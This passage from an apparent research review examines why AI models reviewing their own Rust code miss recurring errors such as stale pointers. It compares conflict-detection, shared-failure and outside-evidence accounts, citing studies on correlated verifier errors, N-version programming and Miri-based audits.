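Language models are prone to at least some of the same interference. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave syllogisms to people and to several models, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Both were more accurate when valid conclusions were believable and invalid ones were not. This shows that believability can mislead a model, but not that the model detects the conflict.

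Such a conflict might show up in at least three places. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and developers usually make the choice partly random. The same question can therefore produce different answers, which might be a sign of competing responses. The model might also assign a low probability to its answer, or rate it as doubtful when asked. Finally, its hidden states, the numbers the network computes between input and output, may contain a signal of the conflict.

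Larger models are better at detecting conflicts when asked about them directly. *ConInstruct* (2025) tested whether models could spot incompatible instructions. GPT-4o scored 84.9% on average, compared with 49.4% for random guessing. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters missed more conflicts, even when the instructions contained several.

A model that can recognise a conflict may still not mention it. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested models with instructions to adopt two incompatible personas. The models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses when asked whether they could satisfy both instructions, but stated it in only 22% when they simply answered a task under them. Another 36% of the task responses mentioned some tension. The gap was widest for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models. A code review request falls somewhere between these two conditions, because the user asks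 for problems without saying where to look.

A model's hidden states can reveal that its inputs conflict even when its answer is wrong. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of statements that pointed to different conclusions. They could distinguish conflicting inputs from consistent ones by the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B. Yet when resolving the conflict took several steps of inference, Llama-3.1-8B found the right answer only 24.8% of the time. The best model they tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 2025, did so 44.3% of the time. Yang and colleagues describe the models as having a latent awareness of conflict. A more cautious reading is that the network contains the information but may not use it. The conflict in the study was also between supplied texts. A model reviewing `push_and_first`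 has only one text, so the competing response would have to come from what it learned in training.

Ruddell (2026), in *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, looked for a warning in a model's hidden states before it settled on a wrong answer. Of the three instruction-tuned models he could evaluate, all with 7 billion parameters or fewer, only Phi-3-mini showed one. The signal came 57 tokens ahead when the model always chose the most probable next token. With random sampling, the detection rate fell from 100% to 34%. This is a preliminary study by one author at a company, and he releases the exact formulas only on request. At most, it suggests that some small models show such warnings, but not reliably.

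Instability during a long chain of reasoning is another possible sign of error. But *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) reports that a substantial share of wrong reasoning traces, which it calls "stable wrong", were among the most stable.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define this kind of error precisely. They take the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable next token, then sample 15 more answers to the same question with some randomness. If the first answer is wrong, the error is self-consistent when all 15 samples mean the same thing as that answer, and inconsistent when any of them differs.

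The definition is strict, so some errors that Tan and colleagues count as inconsistent could be very persistent. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 95% of the time, the chance that 15 independent samples all repeat it is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%.

One study counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so a greater share of their errors were the kind that repeated sampling would not expose. The models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

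Tan and colleagues then tested how well several detectors separated wrong answers from right ones. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The ranges below cover four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on both sets of questions.

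| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of meanings across sampled answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability the model assigned to its answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own judgement of its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, with a second model's hidden states added | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

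The failure in the first row follows largely from the definition, because a method that detects disagreement will detect nothing when every sample agrees. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) makes the same point, and adds that a wide spread of meanings indicates uncertainty but not its cause. De Neys's *U* has the same limitation.

The model's own judgement is more informative, because the definition allows a model to repeat an answer and then judge it wrong. It is also the closest of these detectors to a same-model review. It did worse on self-consistent errors for every model and both sets of questions, though it usually stayed above chance. The classifier did better, which suggests that hidden states contain some evidence of error that the model's own verdict doesn't reflect. But the classifier needed training on answers that researchers had marked right or wrong, which a reviewer that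 simply reads code doesn't have.

Adding a second model improved the scores. One reason may be that different models repeat different errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But the second model's greater ability may explain part of the gain. When Tan and colleagues checked Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, adding Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family, raised the score on self-consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.869. Adding Llama3.1-70B, from a different family, raised it only slightly more, to 0.879.

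All of this evidence comes from short factual answers. Self-consistency is harder to measure in code, because two drafts can look quite different and still contain the same stale pointer. Researchers would have to group drafts by their faults instead of their wording.

### Predictions for stable and unstable errors

Suppose developers give a model the same coding task many times, and let *q* be the share of its drafts that contain a stale pointer. At *q* = 0.5, half the drafts avoid the error, for example by reading `v[0]` after the push. The safe version is then a strong competing answer, and the model should tend to produce it when reviewing a faulty draft. As *q* approaches 1, the model almost never produces the safe version, so nothing conflicts with the faulty one. The conflict-detection view therefore predicts that a model reviewing its own code will catch errors it makes only some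 of the time and miss those it makes every time.

Comparing several drafts should fail in the same way. The chance that five independent drafts all contain the error is *q*⁵, which is about 3% when *q* = 0.5 but about 90% when *q* = 0.98. Asking the model to solve the task again without seeing the draft won't help much either if it nearly always makes the same mistake.

The weakest step in this argument is the inference from how a model writes to how it reviews. People can recognise names they can't recall, and reading a raw pointer next to a push might likewise trigger a rule that never affects how the model writes. If same-model verifiers catch many errors with *q* close to 1, the prediction is wrong.

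Researchers could test it by estimating *q* for many tasks and having the same model review one faulty draft from each. The catch rate should fall as *q* rises. The rate could also fall because some bugs are hard for every model, so a second model of similar overall ability should review the same drafts. If the view is right, the second model's catch rate should depend much less on the first model's *q*.

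For the four arrangements, the view makes the following predictions.

Same-context review should miss some unstable errors as well as stable ones. The generator's reasons remain in the context, which strengthens the first response and lowers *U*. Yang and colleagues found that models summarising conflicting texts tend to favour whichever evidence comes first, and here the generator's reasons come before any objection.

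Fresh-context review removes those reasons, so a weaker competing response has a better chance of raising doubt. The gain should be largest for errors with an intermediate *q*, and repeated reviews should increase it. Fresh-context review should make little difference for errors that the model makes every time.

On the conflict-detection view, cross-model review should help most with errors that the first model repeats, provided that the second model doesn't share them. The default-interventionist view also allows a second model to do better, but it gives no particular reason to expect the gain to be concentrated on those errors.

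An outside check doesn't depend on an internal conflict. De Neys notes that outside feedback can prompt slow thinking by contradicting what a person expected. A report of undefined behaviour from Miri should therefore prompt a second look whether *q* is 0.5 or 1. If Miri reports no errors, there is still nothing to prompt a second look from a model that always makes the error.

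## The shared-failure view: what counts is whether writer and checker fail on the same cases

The default-interventionist and conflict-detection views both explain a missed bug by the checker's thinking. Engineers of safety-critical software have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s without any theory of thinking, by counting how often two parties fail on the same case.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give the example of checking a long calculation. You would trust a colleague's check more than your own repetition, because the colleague will probably make different mistakes. On the shared-failure view, a check is useful mostly because of that difference. If the colleague learned the same wrong method as you, their check adds little, however carefully they work.

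### Separate programmers, same mistakes

In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program separately. All the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together on one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255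 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 such inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest this may be because compilers and ordinary tests remove the unusual slips and leave the misconceptions that many people share, though they did not test this explanation. The same could happen to AI-written code that has compiled and passed its tests before a reviewer sees it.

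The review *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three of these programs, combined by voting, were still on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did worse than some single programs.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why programmers who never communicate would still fail together. Let θ(*x*) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. Two programmers chosen at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

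E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the value expected if the programs fail independently. The second is positive unless every input is equally hard. If one program fails on an input, that input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this to programmers who use different methods and may find different inputs hard. The variance then becomes a covariance. If this is negative, the programs fail together less often than if they failed independently.

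### From programmers to checkers

Littlewood and colleagues (2000) applied the same mathematics to fault-finding methods. Their data came from an experiment on railway signalling software, in which 27 students looked for faults by reading code and 36 looked by running tests. The experimenters planted 16 faults in two programs, and either method could in principle find any of them. On average, the readers missed 43% of the faults and the testers missed 48%.

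In the model, two readers working separately would both miss 24.4% of the faults. A reader and a tester would both miss 18.9%, below the 20.6% expected if their misses were independent. A tester alone misses more faults than a reader alone, but adding a tester to a reader helps more than adding a second reader because the two methods miss different faults. Readers missed the four faults involving train route labels 70% of the time, and testers 29%. On the other 12 faults, readers missed 33% and testers 55%.

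*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses the same kind of formula for an AI model that writes code and another that checks it. For a task *x*, let *g*(*x*) be the chance that the generator makes an error and *m*(*x*) the chance that the verifier misses that error. The chance that an error escapes is then *g*(*x*)*m*(*x*), and the share of all tasks with an escaped error is the average, E[*gm*].

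The covariance of *g* and *m* measures whether they tend to be high on the same tasks. It is the average of (*g* − E[*g*])(*m* − E[*m*]), which multiplies out to E[*gm*] − E[*g*]E[*m*]. Rearranging gives

E[*gm*] = E[*g*]E[*m*] + Cov(*g*, *m*).

Suppose that 90% of tasks are easy and 10% are hard, with these made-up rates:

| | Easy tasks (90%) | Hard tasks (10%) | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
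| Generator makes an error (*g*) | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.105 |
| Verifier misses it (*m*) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Error escapes (*gm*) | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.063 |

If *g* and *m* were uncorrelated, errors would escape on about 2.8% of tasks (0.105 × 0.27). They escape on 6.3%, and the covariance accounts for the other 3.5 percentage points. A developer who knows only that the verifier misses 27% of errors on an average task would expect it to catch 73% of the generator's errors. The verifier catches 40%, because most of those errors are on the hard tasks.

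A second verifier that misses 30% of errors on every task, easy or hard, has a slightly worse average miss rate than the first. But it misses errors on only 3.15% of tasks, half as many as the first. Halving the first verifier's miss rate on the easy tasks would only reduce that share from 6.3% to about 5.9%. So a verifier's average accuracy can poorly predict how well it will check a particular generator.

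### Why repeating the check adds little

Running the first verifier five times and rejecting the code if any run flags an error should help a lot on the easy tasks. But even if the runs are independent on each task, all five miss an error on a hard task with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. Errors still escape on about 3.5% of tasks, compared with about 0.015% if the 27% miss rate applied equally to every error.

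Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives a general theory of this effect. The wrong answers that survive one check are disproportionately the ones that fool the verifier, so the remaining errors get harder to catch with each check. In one of Han's calculations, half of the answers start out wrong, a single check accepts 30% of the wrong ones, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 0.24% if the verdicts were independent. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data.

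Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured a related case, in which one verifier marks several answers to the same question. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered each of 24,998 maths questions eight times, and a rule-based program marked the answers. The program's errors on answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53. Eight such answers carry about as much information for estimating an error rate as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent ones.

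If a verifier's false acceptances cluster in the same way, a generator that keeps resubmitting will get nearly any wrong draft accepted on some tasks and hardly any on others. But differences in question difficulty could produce the correlation in Xin's study even without a blind spot in the verifier, and Xin did not separate the two causes.

### Coding agents repeat the old experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's missile specification to five coding agents, which ran 23 models between them. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to the million-input trial.

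Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, against an expected 115. The main cause was a geometry mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs measured the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much bigger than the smallest one that contains them. Changing the language or agent often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both sometimes failed, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

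Majority voting still reduced failures, from a mean of 387 per program to 131 per group across all 17,296 possible groups of three. This drop somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because a single program produced 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, and two sound programs can easily outvote one bad one. Voting did not help when two of the three programs shared the geometry mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so a developer who knew this in advance could have used one of them without voting.

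This is one well-known problem, whose specification has been public since the 1980s. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests. Of the rest, 88% were fully correct on average across problems, and voting among five raised this to 91%.

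Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figures were only 27% and 24%. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. No combination beat the best single model, which was right 98% of the time.

Programs that fail on different inputs can still share a fault. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same mistake. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's cells were arranged. Counting shared failures can therefore understate how much two writers have in common.

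The twelve models did not include the largest ones available, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems. It is also unclear whether models will fail more or less alike as they improve. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the opposite on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate pairs gave matching wrong answers more often, even when the two models came from different companies.

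The two studies measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Strong models get few questions wrong, and those may be the ones with one especially tempting wrong option. Nogueira and colleagues tested whether two faulty programs failed on the same tests. Their measure is more relevant to code review, but neither study had a model review anything.

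### Does this carry over to a writer and a checker?

Most of this evidence compares writers with other writers, so it applies most directly to a verifier that solves the task again and compares its result with the draft. Such a verifier misses an error whenever it makes the same one. Kim and colleagues show how this works by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The model marks wrong answers as correct when it shares the mistake, so it overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

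A reviewer that reads the draft could do better than this, because recognising a mistake is sometimes easier than avoiding it. It could also do worse, because the draft can mislead a reviewer who would have solved the task correctly alone. Two writers who work separately don't face that risk, since they don't see each other's mistakes. A high correlation between writers is therefore a reason to suspect a high covariance between writer and checker, but it does not show how large that covariance is. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet directly measured whether models that build, defend and attack software all fail together.

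A positive covariance also has two possible causes. The writer and checker may share a gap that other models don't have, in which case a different checker should help. Or the task may be hard for everyone, and then a different model will probably miss the error too. Knight and Leveson's students shared mistakes even though they came from two universities.

Ghanem proposes measuring dependence by dividing the verifier's miss rate on the generator's own errors by its miss rate on independently planted errors. In the worked case, if the planted errors are spread evenly over the tasks, the ratio is 60% to 27%, or about 2.2. But this ratio could arise just because both the verifier and the generator have trouble with hard tasks. To show a shared blind spot, researchers would have to compare the verifier's misses on the generator's errors with its misses on other models' errors in the same tasks.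 *Verification Mirage* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for questions about medical images.

### Is the formula a prediction?

The covariance formula is true for any *g* and *m*, so no experiment could refute it. A developer who measures the escapes and then calculates the covariance from them has only restated the result. The formula gives a testable prediction only if someone specifies the covariance before measuring the escapes.

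Littlewood and colleagues (2001) concede that estimating how hard an input is under Eckhardt and Lee's model would require many independently written programs for the same job, which no new project has. Language models make this estimate much easier to get. A developer can have a model attempt the same task a hundred times and count the errors to estimate *g*(*x*). Estimating *m*(*x*) takes more work, because someone has to determine which drafts are wrong without relying on the verifier.

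The estimate must also hold for new code. Littlewood and colleagues (2000) suggest grouping faults into classes and measuring each method's miss rate per class. On the railway data, two classes gave a combined miss rate of 18.8% for a reader and a tester, close to the actual 18.9%. For two readers, the estimate was 20.7% against an actual 24.4%, because faults within a class still differed in difficulty. Both estimates were checked on the data used to set the rates, not on new programs. For unsafe Rust, the classes might be stale pointers, data races and invalid values. A developer could measure both miss rates for each class on one set of projects, predict how many faults would escape in another, and check the prediction.

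Even without exact numbers, the view implies that the covariance should fall as the writer and checker have less in common, and that this should matter more than how long the checker thinks. If longer reviews by the same model caught as many of its frequent errors as reviews by a different model did, shared failure would be a poor guide to designing checks.

The other two views can still explain why *m* is high on particular tasks. The conflict-detection view predicts that a model will miss the errors it nearly always makes, which implies that its failures in writing and reviewing covary positively. The shared-failure view predicts this pattern whatever its psychological cause, and also predicts it between different models that learned the same mistake.

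### Predictions for the four arrangements

The covariance between writer and checker failures should be largest in same-context review, because an assumption that misled the draft, such as that the vector would always have spare capacity, is still in the context and can mislead the review. Extra thinking should mostly help with errors that the generator rarely makes, which add little to the number of errors that escape review.

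Fresh-context review removes assumptions that arose in one conversation but keeps the model's general habits. It should catch more one-off mistakes than same-context review, but few additional habitual ones. The study by Nogueira and colleagues is consistent with this, since new instructions barely changed which errors a model's programs shared. On this view, fresh-context review should perform more like same-context review than like review by a model with different habits.

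For cross-model review, the best reviewer is the one that misses the fewest of the generator's errors, which may not be the one with the best average score. In the worked case, the reviewer that misses 30% everywhere is worse overall but catches more of the generator's errors. If every available model tends to miss stale pointers, changing the model should barely improve the review of `push_and_first`, just as changing the agent often failed to remove the geometry mistake.

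An outside check should have the lowest covariance for the errors it can detect. Miri follows fixed rules, so its results don't depend on how ordinary the code looks. But a checker with fixed rules can still make clustered errors, as Xin's marking program did on certain kinds of answer, such as those with square roots. The choice of tests can also raise the covariance. If the model that failed to account for full vectors also writes the tests, it may give every test vector spare capacity, and Miri will then miss the error on the same tasks where the model makes it.

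## The outside-evidence view: a check is worth what it observes beyond the model

Jung and colleagues describe undefined behaviour that was once present in a widely used Rust library for generating random numbers. The code had a special path for x86 processors, with a comment saying that x86 allows unaligned reads (reads from an address that isn't a multiple of the size the data type requires). That is true, but Rust forbids such reads on every processor. A reviewer who didn't know Rust's rule would probably have found the comment convincing, and a longer look or a second reviewer with the same belief would not have helped. Miri found the error because it checks the alignment of every memory access.

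On the outside-evidence view, a verdict is reliable when it rests on an observation that the model's reasoning can't change. Slow thinking and second opinions help mostly when they lead to such an observation. On a strong version of the view, a model's judgement is worth little without one. On a weaker version, models can find errors by reading, but no one should rely on what they find until someone has run something.

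### How Miri checks a run

Before producing machine code, the Rust compiler translates a program into a simpler intermediate form called MIR. Miri executes this form one statement at a time. It turns off MIR optimisations, which might remove undefined behaviour before Miri could see it. Because Miri simulates the program's memory, it can record facts that a processor doesn't:

- Every allocation, or block of memory, has its own ID, and Miri records when the program frees it.
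- Every byte is either initialised or uninitialised.
- Every pointer has an address and a provenance, which is normally the ID of the allocation it came from.

Miri checks at each memory access that the pointer's allocation still exists and that the access stays inside it. It also checks that values are valid for their types and that threads don't access the same data without synchronisation.

Provenance matters because two pointers can hold the same address and still have different permissions. Jung and colleagues give a program with two variables, `x` and `y`. The program takes a pointer to `y` and adds the distance from `y` to `x`, which produces a pointer with the address of `x`. It then writes 2 through this pointer and asserts that `x` is now 2. With optimisations on, the assertion fails, because the compiler assumes that a pointer derived from `y` can't change `x`. Miri reports the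 write as undefined behaviour because the pointer still carries the ID of `y`.

In the stale-pointer program, `p` carries the ID of the vector's first block. The push needs a bigger block, so Miri creates a new allocation with a new ID and frees the old one. The read through `p` then fails, even if the old address is in use again. For a similar program, Miri's message is "alloc289 has been freed, so this pointer is dangling". The report also marks the lines where the bad read happened and where the memory was allocated and freed. Here those would be the read of `*p`, the `vec!` line and the push, so the report would show that the push freed the memory `p` points to, which a reviewer could easily miss.

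### Rules about overlapping pointers

Some undefined behaviour involves memory that is still allocated. Rust's compiler assumes that while a mutable reference is in use, nothing else reads or changes the same data. The borrow checker enforces this for references but not for raw pointers, so Miri needs a rule it can test as the program runs.

One such rule, Stacked Borrows, gives each pointer a tag and keeps a stack of the tags that may still access each memory location. Creating a pointer adds its tag to the top. Writing through an older pointer removes the tags above its own, and any later use of a removed tag is undefined behaviour. *What's "new" in Miri (and also, there's a Miri paper!)* (Jung, 2025) shows a report from a program that makes a raw pointer from a mutable reference, creates a new mutable reference from the original one, and then writes through the raw pointer. Creating the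 new reference removed the raw pointer's tag, and the report marks the lines that created and invalidated that tag.

A newer model, Tree Borrows, uses a tree to record which pointer each one came from, and accepts some programs that Stacked Borrows rejects. Miri can use either. Rust has not officially adopted a model, so a report of an aliasing violation depends partly on which model the user chose. A report of a read from freed memory doesn't depend on that choice.

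### The test on 100,000 libraries

Jung and colleagues' test, which found undefined behaviour in 7.8% of libraries, started with the 100,778 Rust libraries that had the most recent downloads. The run took 11 days. Of the libraries that built and had tests, 51.8% passed.

The other 40% gave neither a full pass nor a report of undefined behaviour. The largest group, 21.7% of the total, used operations from outside Rust that Miri doesn't support, and another 5.9% ran out of time. Results for individual tests were better, with 70% of about 1.57 million passing. Miri is also slow. On a small benchmark, it took 3,000 to 7,000 times as long as the same program compiled without optimisations.

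Miri's reports seem to be very reliable. A separate project compared Miri's behaviour with that of compiled programs and found many compiler bugs but none in Miri. Programmers regularly tell Miri's developers that a report must be wrong, but Jung and colleagues say the programmer has almost always misunderstood the rules. This is the developers' own account, but it illustrates why, on this view, it is valuable for a verdict not to depend on persuading anyone.

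### What a clean run leaves open

Miri's developers say it can find all "de-facto" undefined behaviour in deterministic Rust programs, meaning everything today's compilers treat as undefined. That claim covers only the execution Miri runs, so a clean result doesn't show that the code is sound. If a test gives `push_and_first` a vector with spare capacity, the result will be clean however many times the test is repeated.

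Repeating a check does help when the program can behave differently each time. Miri uses a random-number generator to choose among the possible behaviours, so users can run the program with many different seeds. Jung and colleagues describe a subtle fault in one of the standard library's locks that Miri hit in about 5% of runs. Sixty independent runs would find such a fault with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Jung also describes early work on combining Miri with GenMC, a tool that can enumerate every behaviour of a concurrent program without unbounded loops, but the combination is still slow and experimental.

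Code in other languages is a bigger gap. Miri's experimental feature for running it doesn't check it for undefined behaviour. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026) gives an example from `ssh2`, a Rust library that wraps a C library. One of its functions returns text stored in a buffer that belongs to the C code. The next call to the function frees that buffer, so the earlier text becomes stale. This resembles the stale vector pointer, except that C code frees the memory and the caller never writes `unsafe`.

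### Sanitizers, model checking and proof

A sanitizer is a set of checks that the compiler builds into a program. AddressSanitizer checks for accesses outside a block or to freed memory, and makes a program less than ten times slower. It covers C as well as Rust, so it can detect errors like the one in `ssh2`. It should also catch the stale vector pointer when the block has moved. But sanitizers work on code that the compiler has already partly translated, and some undefined behaviour may have disappeared by then. Jung and colleagues note that the standard sanitizers don't check provenance or whether values are valid for their types.

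Kani, a bounded model checker, considers many inputs at once. A developer writes a short program, called a harness, that leaves some values open. Kani turns the possible executions into a logical formula, and a solver searches for values that cause a failure. A harness for `push_and_first` could leave the vector's length and capacity open, and the solver could then find the case of a full vector without the developer specifying it. Wang, Liu and Huang (2026) explain in *HarnessLLM* that the developer has to limit how many times loops repeat. A low limit can miss bugs, and a high one can exhaust the computer's memory. Kani also doesn't support provenance or concurrency, and it rejects some legal uses of raw pointers.

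Deductive proof can cover every input. The developer specifies what the code must do and adds annotations, and a tool checks that the code meets the specification. Momeu and Sen cite RustBelt, which proved the soundness of unsafe code in the standard library. A proof for `push_and_first` would fail because nothing guarantees that `p` is still valid after the push. The drawback, Jung and colleagues report, is that tools of this kind need a significant amount of annotation.

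### When a model proposes and a tool decides

Models can do some of this work by suggesting where a bug might be and writing a test for it. In a simple version of this, described in *The unreasonable effectiveness of LLMs for auditing Rust code*, Davidoff (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, a prompt and let it write and run tests. He reported a bug to the library's maintainers if the model could write a test that failed under Miri, and discarded the claim if Miri found nothing wrong.

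Davidoff reported dozens of issues in widely used libraries. The most serious was an out-of-bounds memory write in part of an image decoder. It occurred only on 32-bit systems with very large images, and his own earlier fuzzing (automated testing with many generated inputs) had missed it. He says Miri completely removes false positives, though he first had to switch it to Tree Borrows to avoid some.

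Others have adopted the same rule. In an agent-assisted audit of Rust projects described on the security site Openwall (2026), the auditors reported a suspected bug only if they could reproduce it by running the real code. They discarded or downgraded the rest and called this confirmation "the main quality gate". In *Crustify* (Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues, 2026), agents write Rust wrappers for C libraries, and reviewing agents accept a report of undefined behaviour only if they can reproduce it through the Rust interface. The reviewers found and fixed 8 such defects in one set of wrappers and 13 in another.

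A conventional program can make the proposal instead of a language model. In *UnsafeChecker*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one that analyses Rust code without running it. It tracks what owns each piece of memory, whether the memory is still valid and how it is laid out. On 46 known vulnerabilities, it gave 124 warnings, about half of them correct. Yin and colleagues then ran it on about 10,000 published libraries, where it gave 1,736 distinct warnings, and inspected the results. They counted a warning as a bug only if they could write a program that used the library's safe functions and failed in Miri. This left 114 bugs in 83 libraries. Developers or security experts have confirmed 45 of the bugs, and maintainers have fixed 27. The other warnings were not necessarily false, because Yin and colleagues did not label all of them.

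Momeu and Sen used agents to audit 16 widely used libraries, most of them wrappers for C or C++ code. They confirmed 225 cases of undefined behaviour, 119 of them with AddressSanitizer and only 14 with Miri, which can't check C or C++ code. They reported 83 findings of all kinds to maintainers, who have fixed 26 and rejected none.

### Passing a check that answers a different question

An outside check can be completely reliable and still miss the property that matters. In *C-to-Rust Fallacy*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) translated 116 C programs with known memory errors into Rust, using four automatic tools on each. Of the 464 results, 342 did not compile. A model then revised them using the compiler's error messages, which brought the total that compiled to 413. The original memory error survived in 177 of those, or 43%. The compiler accepted them because the dangerous operations were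 in unsafe code, which it doesn't fully check.

Trying to satisfy the compiler could even undo safety improvements. If C2SaferRust, one of the tools, can't get a function to compile in five attempts, it restores the older, unsafe version. The program then compiles, but with the original bug.

Chen and colleagues also found 77 new errors using a static analyser and a model agent that checked suspected errors with AddressSanitizer and Miri. They used both tools because AddressSanitizer misses some undefined behaviour specific to Rust and Miri can't run many C functions. In one program, the compiler accepted a translation with another stale pointer. The translation created a vector inside an `if` block, kept a raw pointer to its contents, and used the pointer after the block had ended and Rust had freed the vector.

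### How well models do by reading alone

If the strong version of the view is right, models should do badly when nothing outside them decides the verdict. *RUSTMIZAN* (2026) gives the view some support. It tested four models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 173 programs based on 42 known Rust vulnerabilities, some with the flaw and others with the fix. The models could compile and run code, but the verdict was their own judgement.

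The models correctly classified 56% to 65% of the programs. If the 95 programs the study used to score the search for faulty lines were the only vulnerable ones, always answering "vulnerable" would have been right 55% of the time. The models identified at least one faulty line in only 37% to 47% of those 95 programs. Adding misleading comments and names reduced their overall score for locating faulty lines by about 27%. Such changes would not affect Miri, because its results don't depend on comments or names.

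Newer models did much better in a controlled study by Momeu and Sen. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran 24 audits of `git2`, a Rust wrapper for a C library, and filed 838 findings. A judge model, Claude Fable 5.2, rated only one false.

The study also compared findings with and without evidence from a tool. A sanitizer or Miri confirmed 35 of the defects in at least one audit, and the agents reported those defects 505 times. In 231 of those reports, the agent ran nothing and argued from the code or cited an existing bug report. The judge rated all 231 real. Momeu and Sen conclude that the tools confirm bugs rather than discover them.

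This counts against the strong version of the view, but less than it appears to. The 231 reports were bound to be mostly correct, because Momeu and Sen selected defects that a tool had already confirmed. Some of the agents had found the bug in the project's public tracker. The overall rate of one false finding in 838 doesn't have this selection problem, but it depends on the judgment of a model that read the reports without running anything. Other agents later reran the 33 runnable programs in a random sample of 50 findings, and 31 fully reproduced the stored result. The audits also don't show how many wrong suspicions a tool had ruled out before the agent filed anything.

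The two studies also measure different things. *RUSTMIZAN* required a verdict on every program, whereas the auditing agents could report only what they were sure of, so an agent can be right about everything it reports and still miss most of the bugs.

Agents with access to a checking tool often don't use it. Without specific instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 stored a sanitizer's report for only 3 of its 99 findings. When the instructions required evidence, at least 74% of each group's findings met Momeu and Sen's standards for a usable report, compared with at most 51% when they didn't. But the agents did not find more bugs when asked for evidence.

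### The blind spot moves to the choice of test

Miri checks whether a run contains undefined behaviour, but someone has to choose what to run. A model that overlooked full vectors when it wrote `push_and_first` may also leave them out of its tests. Its mistake would then affect which cases Miri checks, though not Miri's verdict on them.

The made-up tasks from the previous section show how much this could matter. The generator makes errors on 5% of the easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones, which make up a tenth of all tasks. Suppose Miri never misjudges a run, but the generator's own tests trigger 90% of the errors on easy tasks and only 20% on hard ones. Errors then escape on 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 5.25% of all tasks. The generator makes errors on 10.5% of tasks, so half of its errors escape even though Miri judges every run correctly.

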